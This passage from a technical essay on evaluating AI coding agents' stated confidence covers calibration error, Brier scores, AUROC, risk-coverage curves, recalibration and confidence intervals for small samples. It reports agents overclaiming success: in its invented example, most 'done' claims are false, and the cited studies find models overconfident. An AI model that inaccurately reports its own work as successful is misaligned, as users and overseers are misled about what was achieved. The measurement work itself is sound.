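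For GPT, the prompt seems only to have shifted confidence. For the other two, it seems to have helped separate successes from failures, though chance could explain both results (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini). A failed patch for the library catalogue Open Library shows how searching for bugs can help. The patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it 25%.

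The confidence estimates made during the work also fell without becoming better at separating successes from failures, except perhaps for Gemini. Between 25% and 75% of the way through the steps, GPT's ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19, lower than with the bug-finding prompt, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both points. Claude's confidence fell more on attempts that went on to succeed (by 0.46) than on attempts that failed (by 0.38), which fits the drop in its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.52.

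Shifts can also mislead a developer choosing how to combine estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of the estimates made before and after GPT's work, ECE was 0.32 and AUROC was 0.57. Taking the higher one gave an ECE of 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.68, the highest AUROC of any model or method in the study. They conclude that the more cautious of two conflicting estimates is usually correct, but when 65% of attempts fail and nearly all the estimates are too high, the lower number will usually be closer to the outcome even if it carries less information. A developer who can recalibrate the estimates would do better to start with the higher one, if its AUROC advantage held on more tasks.

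A shift in confidence can still be useful to someone who acts on a fixed threshold. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete half of them, so accepting everything would break even on average. After seeing its earlier results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts and its profits rose, although its AUROC didn't improve. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but it kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and roughly broke even. Claude's estimates were already somewhat informative, and it began to profit from them when it stopped accepting nearly every contract.

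### Recalibration and near-constant predictions

If GPT's improvement was only a shift, recalibration should do at least as well as the bug-finding prompt. Recalibration did much better, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the prompt, which also cost more than twice as much per attempt as an ordinary review. However, Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they tested the fitted curve on tasks they hadn't used to fit it.

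If the same 100 tasks were used to fit the Platt scaling and to measure ECE, an ECE of 0.01 would be almost automatic. Platt scaling normally makes the mean corrected probability equal to the base rate of the data used for fitting, so ECE would be zero if all the corrected probabilities fell into one bin. Stating the base rate of 0.35 for every task would also give an ECE of zero.

A separate set of tasks would be a harder test. Suppose an evaluator measured GPT's success rate on 50 tasks, then used that rate as the stated confidence for each of another 50. The success rates on the two sets would typically differ by about 0.08 by chance alone, and that difference would be the ECE.

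Cross-validation can hide this error. The evaluator corrects each part of the data with a curve fitted to the other parts, so a near-constant prediction will be slightly too high for some parts and slightly too low for others. These errors cancel when all the predictions share a bin. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether each of its actions had brought it closer to its goal, and its confidence in these judgements had an AUROC of only 0.53. Cross-validated Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.20 to 0.0003 because every corrected value fell into a single bin. Mammen and colleagues also used cross-validation to produce their recalibrated baseline, which had an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52.

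More informative estimates can look worse on this test. The *EmbodiedMonitor* models made one forecast before each task and one report after it, and the ECE for these estimates was still between 0.07 and 0.14 after correction. The estimates were probably spread over more bins, and with only 100 tasks, each bin would have held so few estimates that chance could cause visible errors.

The conclusion about GPT would hold even if the ECE on new tasks were 0.08 instead of 0.01, since that is still far below the bug-finding prompt's 0.30. Always stating 0.35 would also give a Brier score of 0.23 on these tasks, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary review and 0.31 for the bug-finding prompt. For the other two models, none of the methods that Kaddour and colleagues tried beat a constant set to the model's base rate. The lowest Brier scores were 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, while the constants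 would have scored 0.17 and 0.20.

### Training can add signal

Training can improve the order of an agent's confidence estimates, whereas Platt scaling can only keep that order or reverse it. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recorded attempts in three simulated environments, rewarding it when its confidence at each step matched the attempt's outcome. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 in text games and from 0.46 to 0.85 in online shopping.

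Part of this gain may reflect how far the attempt had got rather than how well it was going. A simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in the same environments, beating the trained agent in the first two. When Hathidara removed the influence of both factors from the trained agent's confidence, its AUROC was 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81. After the same adjustment, the untrained agent scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so training had added some signal beyond step number and output length, most clearly in the shopping tasks.

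## Risk-coverage curves and accepting only confident claims

AUROC measures how well an agent's confidence ranks its attempts, but a user deciding which work to accept needs to know how much of the accepted work will be wrong. A *risk-coverage curve* shows this for every confidence threshold by plotting *selective risk*, the share of accepted attempts that failed, against *coverage*, the share of all attempts that the user accepts.

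### Building the curve

The evaluator sets the threshold at the highest stated probability, then lowers it to each of the other stated probabilities in turn, counting the accepted attempts and the failures among them each time. The invented agent stated three different probabilities, so its curve has three points.

| Accept if the stated probability is at least | Accepted | Failed | Coverage | Selective risk |
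|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 36 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 52 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The middle row matches the agent's own rule for writing "done", so its selective risk is the share of success claims that are false. To reach a coverage between these points, the user has to choose at random among attempts with the same stated probability. At a coverage of 0.7, for example, the user would accept all 60 attempts rated 0.9 and a random 10 of the 20 rated 0.6.

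In the first row, even the agent's most confident claims fail more often than not, which a user could not tell from its AUROC of 0.65. On easier tasks with a base rate of 90%, an agent with the same AUROC could be wrong on only 7% of its claims at 0.9.

Much of the invented agent's risk is unavoidable. Only 30 attempts succeeded, so anyone who accepts 60 will accept at least 30 failures, a risk of 0.50, however good the ranking. With a base rate *b* and coverage *c*, the success rate among accepted attempts can't exceed *b*/*c* (or 1, if that is lower). Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, recommend checking this limit before comparing confidence measures. They asked eight small language models to diagnose patients from lists of findings. On very rare diseases, no model's first suggestion was right more than 4.6% of the time. If a clinician accepted the most confident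 10% of a model's suggestions, at most 46% of those would be right, even with a perfect ranking. This limit applies even to Qwen-32B, whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on these cases.

At the top of the range, some coding agents do much better than the invented one. In *EET* (2026), a language model scored patches from 0 to 100. Depending on the agent and model, 63.6% to 92.6% of patches with scores above 90 passed the tests, compared with 8.7% to 13.8% of those below 40. *EET* calls the scores reasonably well calibrated, but I think that is too generous because a score above 90 can mean only a 64% chance of passing. Users can still use the scores to separate good patches from bad ones.

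Recalibration wouldn't help that user much, because it normally keeps the attempts in the same order. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that recalibrating the confidence of code models hardly changed the trade-off between risk and coverage. At a given coverage, the user still accepts the same wrong predictions, although their confidence scores are more accurate. Training can change the order, and Hathidara's trained agent also did better than the untrained one when it acted only on its more confident steps.

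### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverages from 0 to 1. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) points out that this is the expected risk if someone picks the coverage at random. A lower AURC is better. The invented agent's AURC is 0.62, compared with 0.70 for a random ranking and 0.34 for a perfect one.

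A few confident failures can dominate the AURC. If the most confident of 100 attempts fails, selective risk is 1 at a coverage of 0.01 and at least 0.5 at a coverage of 0.02, and the failure still counts at every higher coverage. It adds 0.052 to the AURC in total. A failure in the middle of the ranking adds about 0.007, and one at the bottom adds 0.0001.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the general rule that, in a large set, AURC is the failure rate with each failure weighted by −ln *q*, where *q* is the fraction of attempts with higher confidence. The weight is 4.6 for a failure 1% of the way down the confidence ranking and 0.69 for one halfway down. The most confident 10% of attempts carry a third of the total weight.

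This can make the AURC favour the worse of two systems. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) compared two image classifiers in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. One was more accurate and had a better confidence ranking, but its AURC was worse because it made a few very confident errors. Four of the more accurate classifier's 446 failures caused the early peaks in its risk curve. Many of the images behind the most confident failures were ambiguous or mislabelled.

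Agents' recorded outcomes contain similar errors. In *SWE-Duel*, for example, some valid repairs failed a hidden test. AURC would heavily penalise an agent that was rightly confident in such a repair.

### Counting failures among all attempts

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted failures by all attempts instead of by the accepted ones. They call the result *generalized risk*. For the invented agent, it is 0.36, 0.52 and 0.70 at the three thresholds. The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the average share of all attempts that fail and that the user nevertheless accepts. It depends only on AUROC and the base rate *b*:

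AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *b*(1 − *b*) + ½(1 − *b*)²

For the invented agent, this gives

0.348 × 0.3 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7² = 0.073 + 0.245 = 0.318

A random ranking would give 0.350 and a perfect one 0.245. The first term comes from ranking some failures above successes, and the second comes from failing 70% of the time, so no ranking can remove it.

An evaluator can also compute AUGRC directly from the ranks. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) gives a formula in which a failure at rank *r* among *n* attempts, counting from the most confident, adds (*n* − *r* + ½)/*n*². Attempts with the same confidence share their average rank. The invented agent's 60 attempts at 0.9 have an average rank of 30.5, those at 0.6 have 70.5 and those at 0.2 have 90.5, so

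AUGRC = (36 × 70 + 16 × 30 + 18 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.318

The weights fall linearly, so the most confident failure counts about twice as much as one in the middle, instead of seven times as much.

| | Selective risk at coverage 0.6 | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.318 |
| Always states 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.350 |
| States 0.99 on successes, 0.98 on failures | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.245 |
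| Backwards reviewer | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.400 |

The choice between AURC and AUGRC affects which method looks best. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of measuring an image classifier's confidence, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

When all the confidence measures are applied to the same attempts, however, the base rate is fixed, and AUGRC ranks the measures in the same order as AUROC. AUGRC adds information only when the base rates differ. An agent that succeeds half the time and ranks its attempts at random has an AUGRC of 0.25, almost the same as the 0.245 of an agent that succeeds 30% of the time and ranks its attempts perfectly. Some users would find these agents equally useful, but many would not, so reports should include the success rate and AUROC alongside AUGRC.

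### What an average over thresholds hides

Most users will choose one threshold and keep it, so only one point on the curve matters to them. Suppose another agent makes 100 attempts and succeeds on 30. It states 0.9 confidence on 10 attempts, all of which succeed, and 0.5 on the other 90, of which 20 succeed.

| | Invented agent | Agent with ten sure successes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at coverage 0.1 | 0.60 | 0 |
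| Risk at coverage 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Risk at coverage 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| AURC | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| AUGRC | 0.318 | 0.315 |

The two agents have almost the same AUGRC, but a user who accepts only a tenth of the work without checking it is clearly better off with the second. The AURC does show a difference, because it gives more weight to the top of the ranking. That weighting is a flaw when comparing methods in general, but it suits a user who will accept very little of the work unchecked. A user who accepts 60% or more would be slightly better off with the invented agent, and neither metric shows that.

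*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a method can have the better area under the risk-coverage curve because it does well at 50–70% coverage, but be the wrong choice for someone working at 80%.

The size of an improvement also depends on the chosen point on the curve. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B answered school science questions and then judged its own answers. Using these judgements instead of the average probability of the answer's text cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 0.369 to 0.271, a useful but moderate gain. For a user who could tolerate only 10% errors, the same change raised coverage from 0.9%, which is too low to be useful, to 46.3%.

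All of these curves treat every failure as equally bad, but an agent that is wrongly confident about a database migration does more harm than one wrongly confident about a spelling fix. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every coverage even though one makes much more harmful errors, and that AURC can rank a system higher even when it is worse once harm is counted.

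### Quotas and thresholds

A user can act on an agent's confidence by setting a quota, such as accepting the most confident 10% of attempts. This only requires the confidence scores to rank attempts well, since the stated probabilities could all be far too high without changing which attempts the user accepts. But the quota stays the same however many attempts succeed, so if every attempt in a batch fails, the user still accepts 10% of them.

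The alternative is to accept an attempt whenever the expected gain is positive. If a success is worth *r* and a failure costs *k*, the expected gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*)*k*, where *p* is the probability of success. This is positive when

*p* > *k* / (*r* + *k*)

When a success earns $1 and a failure costs $1, the threshold for accepting a claim is a 0.5 probability of success. When a success earns $2 and a failure still costs $1, the threshold is 1/3. This rule needs calibrated probabilities because the user compares each one with a fixed threshold.

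The following table applies the rule to the invented set, first with the stated probabilities and then with the recalibrated values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Profit if a success earns $1 | Profit if a success earns $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | −$40 | −$10 |
| Use the stated probabilities | −$24 | $4 |
| Use the recalibrated probabilities | $0 | $12 |

With the stated probabilities, the user accepts 80 attempts whether a success earns $1 or $2. With the recalibrated probabilities, the user accepts none at $1, which improves the result by $24, and the 60 most confident at $2, which improves it by $8. Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of the attempts.

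A user might also set a maximum failure rate and accept as much work as possible within it. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy has the same form for all three aims: accept everything above some threshold, reject everything below it, and, if necessary, choose at random among attempts exactly on it. The aims differ in how the user finds the threshold. With a maximum failure rate of 10%, a user who trusted the invented agent's numbers would accept its claims at 0.9, and 60% of them would be failures. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures this kind of error by setting thresholds for a range of target risks and averaging the distance between each target and the resulting risk.

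### Agents that choose their own contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether language models can use their confidence to make money. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at ranking them. The Claude models did improve from one version to the next, but most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

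The companion post *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) calculates what these estimates would be worth on contracts that pay $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, half of which each model could complete. A model that knew exactly which contracts it could complete would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

A threshold of 0.5 is correct for calibrated probabilities, but GPT-4.1's estimates were so high that it accepted every contract and earned nothing. With a threshold of 0.97, the same estimates would have earned about $0.10 per contract. That figure is probably slightly inflated because the threshold was chosen to work best on the same tasks. Still, GPT-4.1's estimates contained some useful information, although they were too overconfident to be useful as literal probabilities.

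The reason is easy to see from the formula for profit. When half of the contracts are doable,

profit per contract = ½ × (share of doable contracts accepted − share of undoable contracts accepted)

If the invented agent had stated its probabilities before starting work, it would earn about $0.10 per contract by accepting those it rated 0.6 or higher, and $0.14 by accepting only those it rated 0.9. Its AUROC would be 0.65 in both cases. But an agent whose confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures would earn nothing at any threshold, so declining more contracts helps here only if the agent declines those it is more likely to fail.

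Barkan and colleagues then let the models make the decisions themselves. They collected 271 tasks that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could, and adjusted the tasks for two models released later. They arranged the tasks in sequences of nine contracts, with one sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of doable and undoable tasks. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the code and then learned whether the code had passed. It could see all its earlier contracts and results when deciding on the next one.

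Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its profits without improving its AUROC. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of the contracts, the same rate as a perfect forecaster. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC. Some smaller models became worse at ranking the tasks. Even after seeing its own failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed on more than half of the contracts.

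Sonnet's acceptance rate fell far even though its stated probabilities fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues looked for the probability threshold that best explained each model's decisions at each level of accumulated profit. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions, so the models acted consistently on the probabilities they stated. The thresholds were above 0.5, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. For example, a model that accepts only above 0.8 behaves as if losing $1 were four times as bad as gaining $1 is good. With a threshold like this, a small drop in confidence can lead a model to decline many contracts it would otherwise have accepted.

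However, the models may not have been averse to risk. The prompt told them to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed", which is stricter than maximising profit requires. It also told them that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. In response, a model might correct for overconfidence by requiring a higher probability before accepting a contract, while still stating probabilities that are too high. The experiment can't distinguish this from risk aversion. Either way, an agent's choices about which work to take on can be better than its stated probabilities suggest.

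These results come from short tasks, with hidden reasoning switched off so that the models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances. The models are also old by late 2026 standards; the newest are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on longer tasks, fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified with up to 70 tool calls each. They let some of the models reason, but those models did no better than the others. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their AUROC at first, but it then rose slowly on the tasks they were failing. A user who accepted attempts above a fixed confidence threshold would therefore have accepted more of the failing attempts as the work went on. Several Sonnet models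 ranked their attempts significantly better when asked to reflect on the submitted fix, so a user of those models would do better to wait for that final estimate.

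## Measuring with few tasks

An agent can spend hours and many dollars on a single attempt, so most evaluations are small. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running a model once through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars. SWE-bench Multimodal, a similar benchmark with images, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. *AgBench* (2026) needed about 440 hours of computer time to run 60 tasks once under each of 32 configurations. Repeating each task multiplies the time and money needed, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that most of the benchmarks it took from one large leaderboard record a single attempt per task.

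Chance has a large effect on results when there are few tasks. When *AgBench* repeated part of its experiment twice, the number of successes out of 60 differed by up to 6 between runs. Many benchmarks still report one run with no margin of error, according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025).

### Intervals for the invented agent

Suppose each of the invented agent's 100 attempts was at a different, unrelated task. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would have given somewhat different results. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value about 95% of the time. The true value is the result that an unlimited number of such attempts would give.

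For a measure that is an average over *N* attempts, the interval is approximately

average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation / √*N*)

The agent's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.35, so the interval for its Brier score is 0.378 ± 0.069, or 0.31 to 0.45. For a proportion *s*, the standard deviation is √(*s*(1 − *s*)), and *N* is the denominator of the proportion. For the rate of false claims among failures, *N* is therefore 70, not 100.

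| Measure | Value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False claims among failures | 74% | 64% to 85% |
| False claims among success claims | 65% | 55% to 75% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Brier score | 0.378 | 0.31 to 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| Selective risk at a threshold of 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| AURC | 0.62 | 0.51 to 0.73 |
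| AUGRC | 0.318 | 0.26 to 0.37 |

A hundred attempts are enough to show that this agent is badly overconfident, and that its Brier score is worse than the 0.210 it would get by always stating the base rate. They give a much less precise estimate of how well its confidence ranks successes above failures. Its AUROC could be 0.53, which would make the ranking nearly useless, or 0.77, which would make it quite helpful.

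The interval for AUROC needs its own formula because each attempt appears in many pairs. The interval in the table uses Hanley and McNeil's 1982 approximation and is about as wide as those Kaddour and colleagues reported. The approximation doesn't account for the invented agent's many ties. Calculating the interval from the agent's actual pairs gives a narrower range, 0.56 to 0.74.

The precision of AUROC depends mainly on how many times the rarer outcome occurred. If an agent succeeded 95 times and failed 5 times, an AUROC of 0.65 would have an interval of about 0.43 to 0.87. Another 900 successes would narrow it only to 0.44 to 0.86, because every pair of a success and a failure would still include one of the same five failures. Another 45 failures instead would narrow it to 0.56 to 0.74.

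Selective risk has a similar problem at low coverage. The agent with ten sure successes in the previous section had no failures among the ten attempts it rated highest, but that result is compatible with a true risk of up to 31%.

### Why small samples make ECE too high

The measures above are about as likely to come out too low as too high. ECE is different, because it ignores the sign of each bin's error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent makes *n* attempts with a stated probability of *p*. The share that succeed will differ from *p* by chance, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A normally distributed quantity lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so

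expected distance ≈ 0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With ten bins centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) averages about 0.40. The expected ECE is therefore about 0.32/√*n*, although the agent's true calibration error is zero. With ten attempts in each bin, that is 0.10. With a hundred in each, it is 0.03, and it takes a thousand in each, or 10,000 attempts in all, to bring it down to 0.01. In general, if *N* attempts are spread evenly over *B* bins,

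expected ECE of a calibrated agent ≈ 0.32 × √(*B*/*N*)

The bias is much smaller for a badly calibrated agent. If a bin is overconfident by 0.50, chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. For the invented agent, the bias is less than 0.001. Small samples therefore hide part of the difference between well-calibrated and badly calibrated agents, because they mainly make the well-calibrated ones look worse. Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions each time. Its ECE with 15 bins was consistently substantial.

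The bias is a form of overfitting. Kängsepp and colleagues show that computing ECE is equivalent to fitting a separate correction for each bin on the test data, then averaging the sizes of the corrections. They call this the fit-on-the-test view. With more bins, the corrections fit more of the noise. Kängsepp and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to choose the number of bins that best predicts outcomes left out of the fitting.

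### Estimators that correct the bias

The bias is easier to remove from squared errors. On average, chance adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to a bin's squared distance. A *debiased estimator*, which meteorologists developed, subtracts an estimate of this amount:

squared calibration error = sum over all bins of (*n* / *N*) × [(*c* − *s*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)]

As before, *c* is a bin's mean stated probability and *s* is the share of its attempts that succeeded. For the calibrated agent with ten attempts in each of ten bins, the uncorrected figure averages 0.017, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of 0.13, and the corrected figure averages zero. For the invented agent, the correction only lowers the figure from 0.184 to 0.179. The corrected figure for the agent that always states 0.30 is −0.002, and evaluators usually report such negative estimates as zero.

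Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the correction also reduces the amount of data needed. With the correction, the number of predictions needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, rather than to the number itself. Going from 10 bins to 100 would thus require about three times as many predictions with the correction and ten times as many without it.

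The correction assumes that attempts are independent and that each bin holds at least two. It also misses errors that cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 0.02 for an image classifier with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. They used 25,000 images, far more data than most agent evaluations can provide.

Roelofs and colleagues' monotone version of ECE also limits the noise, because it stops adding bins early when each one holds few attempts. In their tests, it was less biased than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated models, but the debiased estimator did better for calibrated ones. The monotone version assumes that success rises with confidence, which they justify by how classifiers learn to output probabilities. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that writes "90%" in a sentence.

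*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. The method splits the data into five parts and corrects the stated probabilities in each part with a recalibration curve fitted to the other four. The estimate uses only the direction of each correction. If the curve lowers an attempt's stated probability, the attempt contributes the stated probability minus the outcome, and if the curve raises it, the attempt contributes the outcome minus the stated probability. The average contribution is the estimated calibration error.

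A curve that lowered all three of the invented agent's probabilities would give exactly 0.40. Because the curve was fitted on other attempts, a calibrated agent's contributions average zero whichever way the curve moves the probabilities. A curve that moves some probabilities in the wrong direction makes the estimate too low on average, so the expected value of V-ECE never exceeds the true error. This guarantee is useful because Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator can be unbiased for every model.

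V-ECE was tested on 176 classifiers with yes-or-no outcomes, using simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. Most estimators fitted to the same data they were evaluating overestimated the error 69% to 98% of the time, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. The standard version of V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error, but only 37% when the error was squared. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the standard version on the unsquared error.

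The smallest test set used to evaluate V-ECE had 915 predictions. With 100 attempts, V-ECE would have to fit each curve to only 80 of them, which is very few for its default method, a combination of many small decision trees. A simple curve seems safer for an agent evaluation. Even on the larger test sets, the simple-curve version was slightly more accurate than the default on the unsquared error.

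### A confidence interval for calibration error

The *bootstrap* gives poor confidence intervals for ECE when the true error is small. It draws new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates ECE for each one. This counts chance deviations from calibration in the original sample as real, and the resampling adds more.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, start from the debiased squared error instead. Its random variation shrinks faster with sample size for a calibrated model than for a miscalibrated one, so one standard formula doesn't suit both. They compute an interval with the formula for miscalibrated models, then adjust it to exclude negative values and to include zero whenever the estimate is small enough to be due to chance. Taking the square roots of its endpoints gives an interval on the usual probability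 scale.

In simulations with 100 predictions, these intervals contained the true error about as often as intended, while bootstrap intervals often missed it when the error was small. The choice of interval also changed the conclusion about a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while the new interval was 0 to 8.3%, which includes zero.

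They also tested four language models that stated their confidence on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. With 20 bins, three of the models had ECEs of 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%, but none of the three was significantly miscalibrated. By the rough formula above, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 14% on 100 questions if its confidence were spread evenly over 20 bins. The three models could still be moderately miscalibrated, because 100 questions are too few to rule that out.

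The method assumes that predictions are independent, that the chance of success changes smoothly with confidence, and that confidence covers the whole range with plenty of predictions in every bin. An agent that only states 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00 breaks the last assumption. In that case, it is simpler to give an interval for the success rate at each stated value. For the invented agent, the interval is 28% to 53% at a stated confidence of 0.9 and 6% to 44% at 0.6, so the agent is clearly overconfident at both. At 0.2, the interval is 1% to 32%, so the agent could be perfectly calibrated there.

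### Repeated attempts and steps are not independent

All the intervals so far assume that each attempt provides new information. Repeated attempts at one task provide much less, because an agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of 512 attempts. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so its results varied on only 35.

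The two sessions gave almost the same total, 103 and 97 successes, but this shows only that the result is repeatable on those 128 tasks. To estimate the success rate on new tasks of the same kind, an evaluator has to allow for the differences between tasks. With *k* attempts per task, the variance is larger than for independent attempts by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It was about 0.66 here. With four attempts per task, the factor is about 3, so the 512 attempts in one session are worth only about 172 independent ones. The standard error of the success rate is 3.0 percentage points, not the 1.75 that the ordinary formula gives. Adding the second session raises the equivalent number only to about 182. An evaluator who wants a precise success rate and can afford 512 attempts should therefore use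 512 different tasks if they are available. Repeats are still necessary for measuring how much an agent varies on one task.

Confidence statements from the same attempt are even less independent, since they all share one outcome. If an agent states its confidence at 20 steps in each of 100 attempts, an evaluator has 2,000 probabilities but only 100 outcomes. Treating them as 2,000 independent cases could make the interval up to 4.5 times too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for related questions or answers.

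The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole tasks. The evaluator draws 50 tasks at random with replacement from a set of 50, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the attempts and steps for each drawn task. The evaluator then calculates the measure on this new set, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This works for Brier scores, AUROC, false-claim rates and risk-coverage curves, but it doesn't remove the bias in ECE.

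The interval for the Brier score would widen from 0.31–0.45 to about 0.26–0.50 if the invented set had 25 tasks with four attempts each, and if squared errors on the same task were as strongly correlated as the outcomes in that coding study.

The evaluator doesn't need the bootstrap for simple averages. *SpatialBench* (2025) gave agents 146 biology problems three times each, averaged the three results for each problem, and treated the 146 averages as the sample. This method would work for the Brier score but not for AUROC, which is not an average over tasks.

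*PhysDesignBench* (2026) resamples the tasks first and then the runs within each task. It also reports an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the overall score with its 26 tasks held fixed. This interval is narrow because it covers only the variation between runs of the same tasks.

Different tasks can also be related. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) resamples families of similar tasks, and points out that repeatedly splitting a fixed pool of families doesn't create new ones. If ten tasks are variations on one bug report, the evaluator should resample them as a group.

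The bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are only a few tasks, or when one outcome is very rare. With 5 failures in 100 tasks, about 1 resample in 170 would contain no failures, so its AUROC would be undefined.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents' separate intervals can overlap even when one agent is clearly better. If both attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can calculate the difference on each task and find an interval for the average difference. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder for both agents.

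If the invented agent found faults in 20 of its confident failures and lowered those estimates to 0.4, its Brier score would fall from 0.378 to 0.248, an improvement of 0.13. Comparing the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks gives an interval of 0.04 to 0.22 for that improvement. Taking the difference on each attempt gives a narrower interval of 0.08 to 0.18.

Averaging repeated attempts before taking differences can help further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems, where a paired comparison with one run of each model has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and averaging over many runs reduces it to 1 or 2.

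For outcomes that are only 0 or 1, *McNemar's test* compares two agents using only the tasks that one solved and the other failed. Suppose one agent solves 30 of 100 tasks and another solves 40. If the first solved 5 tasks that the second failed, and the second solved 15 that the first failed, equally good agents would differ this much by chance about 4% of the time. With 25 and 35 such tasks instead of 5 and 15, the totals would be the same, but the chance would be about 25%. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports this test alongside an interval from resampling tasks. It also reports results from running one unchanged agent twice, three days apart. The average difference was zero, but the interval ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points, so a measured gain of three or four points on those tasks would be little evidence of a real improvement.

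False-claim rates are harder to compare task by task because the two agents usually fail at different tasks, so their rates have different denominators. The evaluator can resample whole tasks, recalculate both rates each time, and calculate a confidence interval from the differences.

Comparing many agents can also produce apparent differences by chance. *DeltaScience* (2026) compared 11 configurations on 65 tasks, which makes 55 pairs, and 45 of the paired intervals excluded zero. If all 11 had been equally good, about three intervals would still have excluded zero.

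### Attempts with no stated probability

Agents sometimes give no probability, or give one the evaluator can't read. Leaving those attempts out is safe only if they resemble the rest, which is unlikely when the agent crashed or ran out of time.

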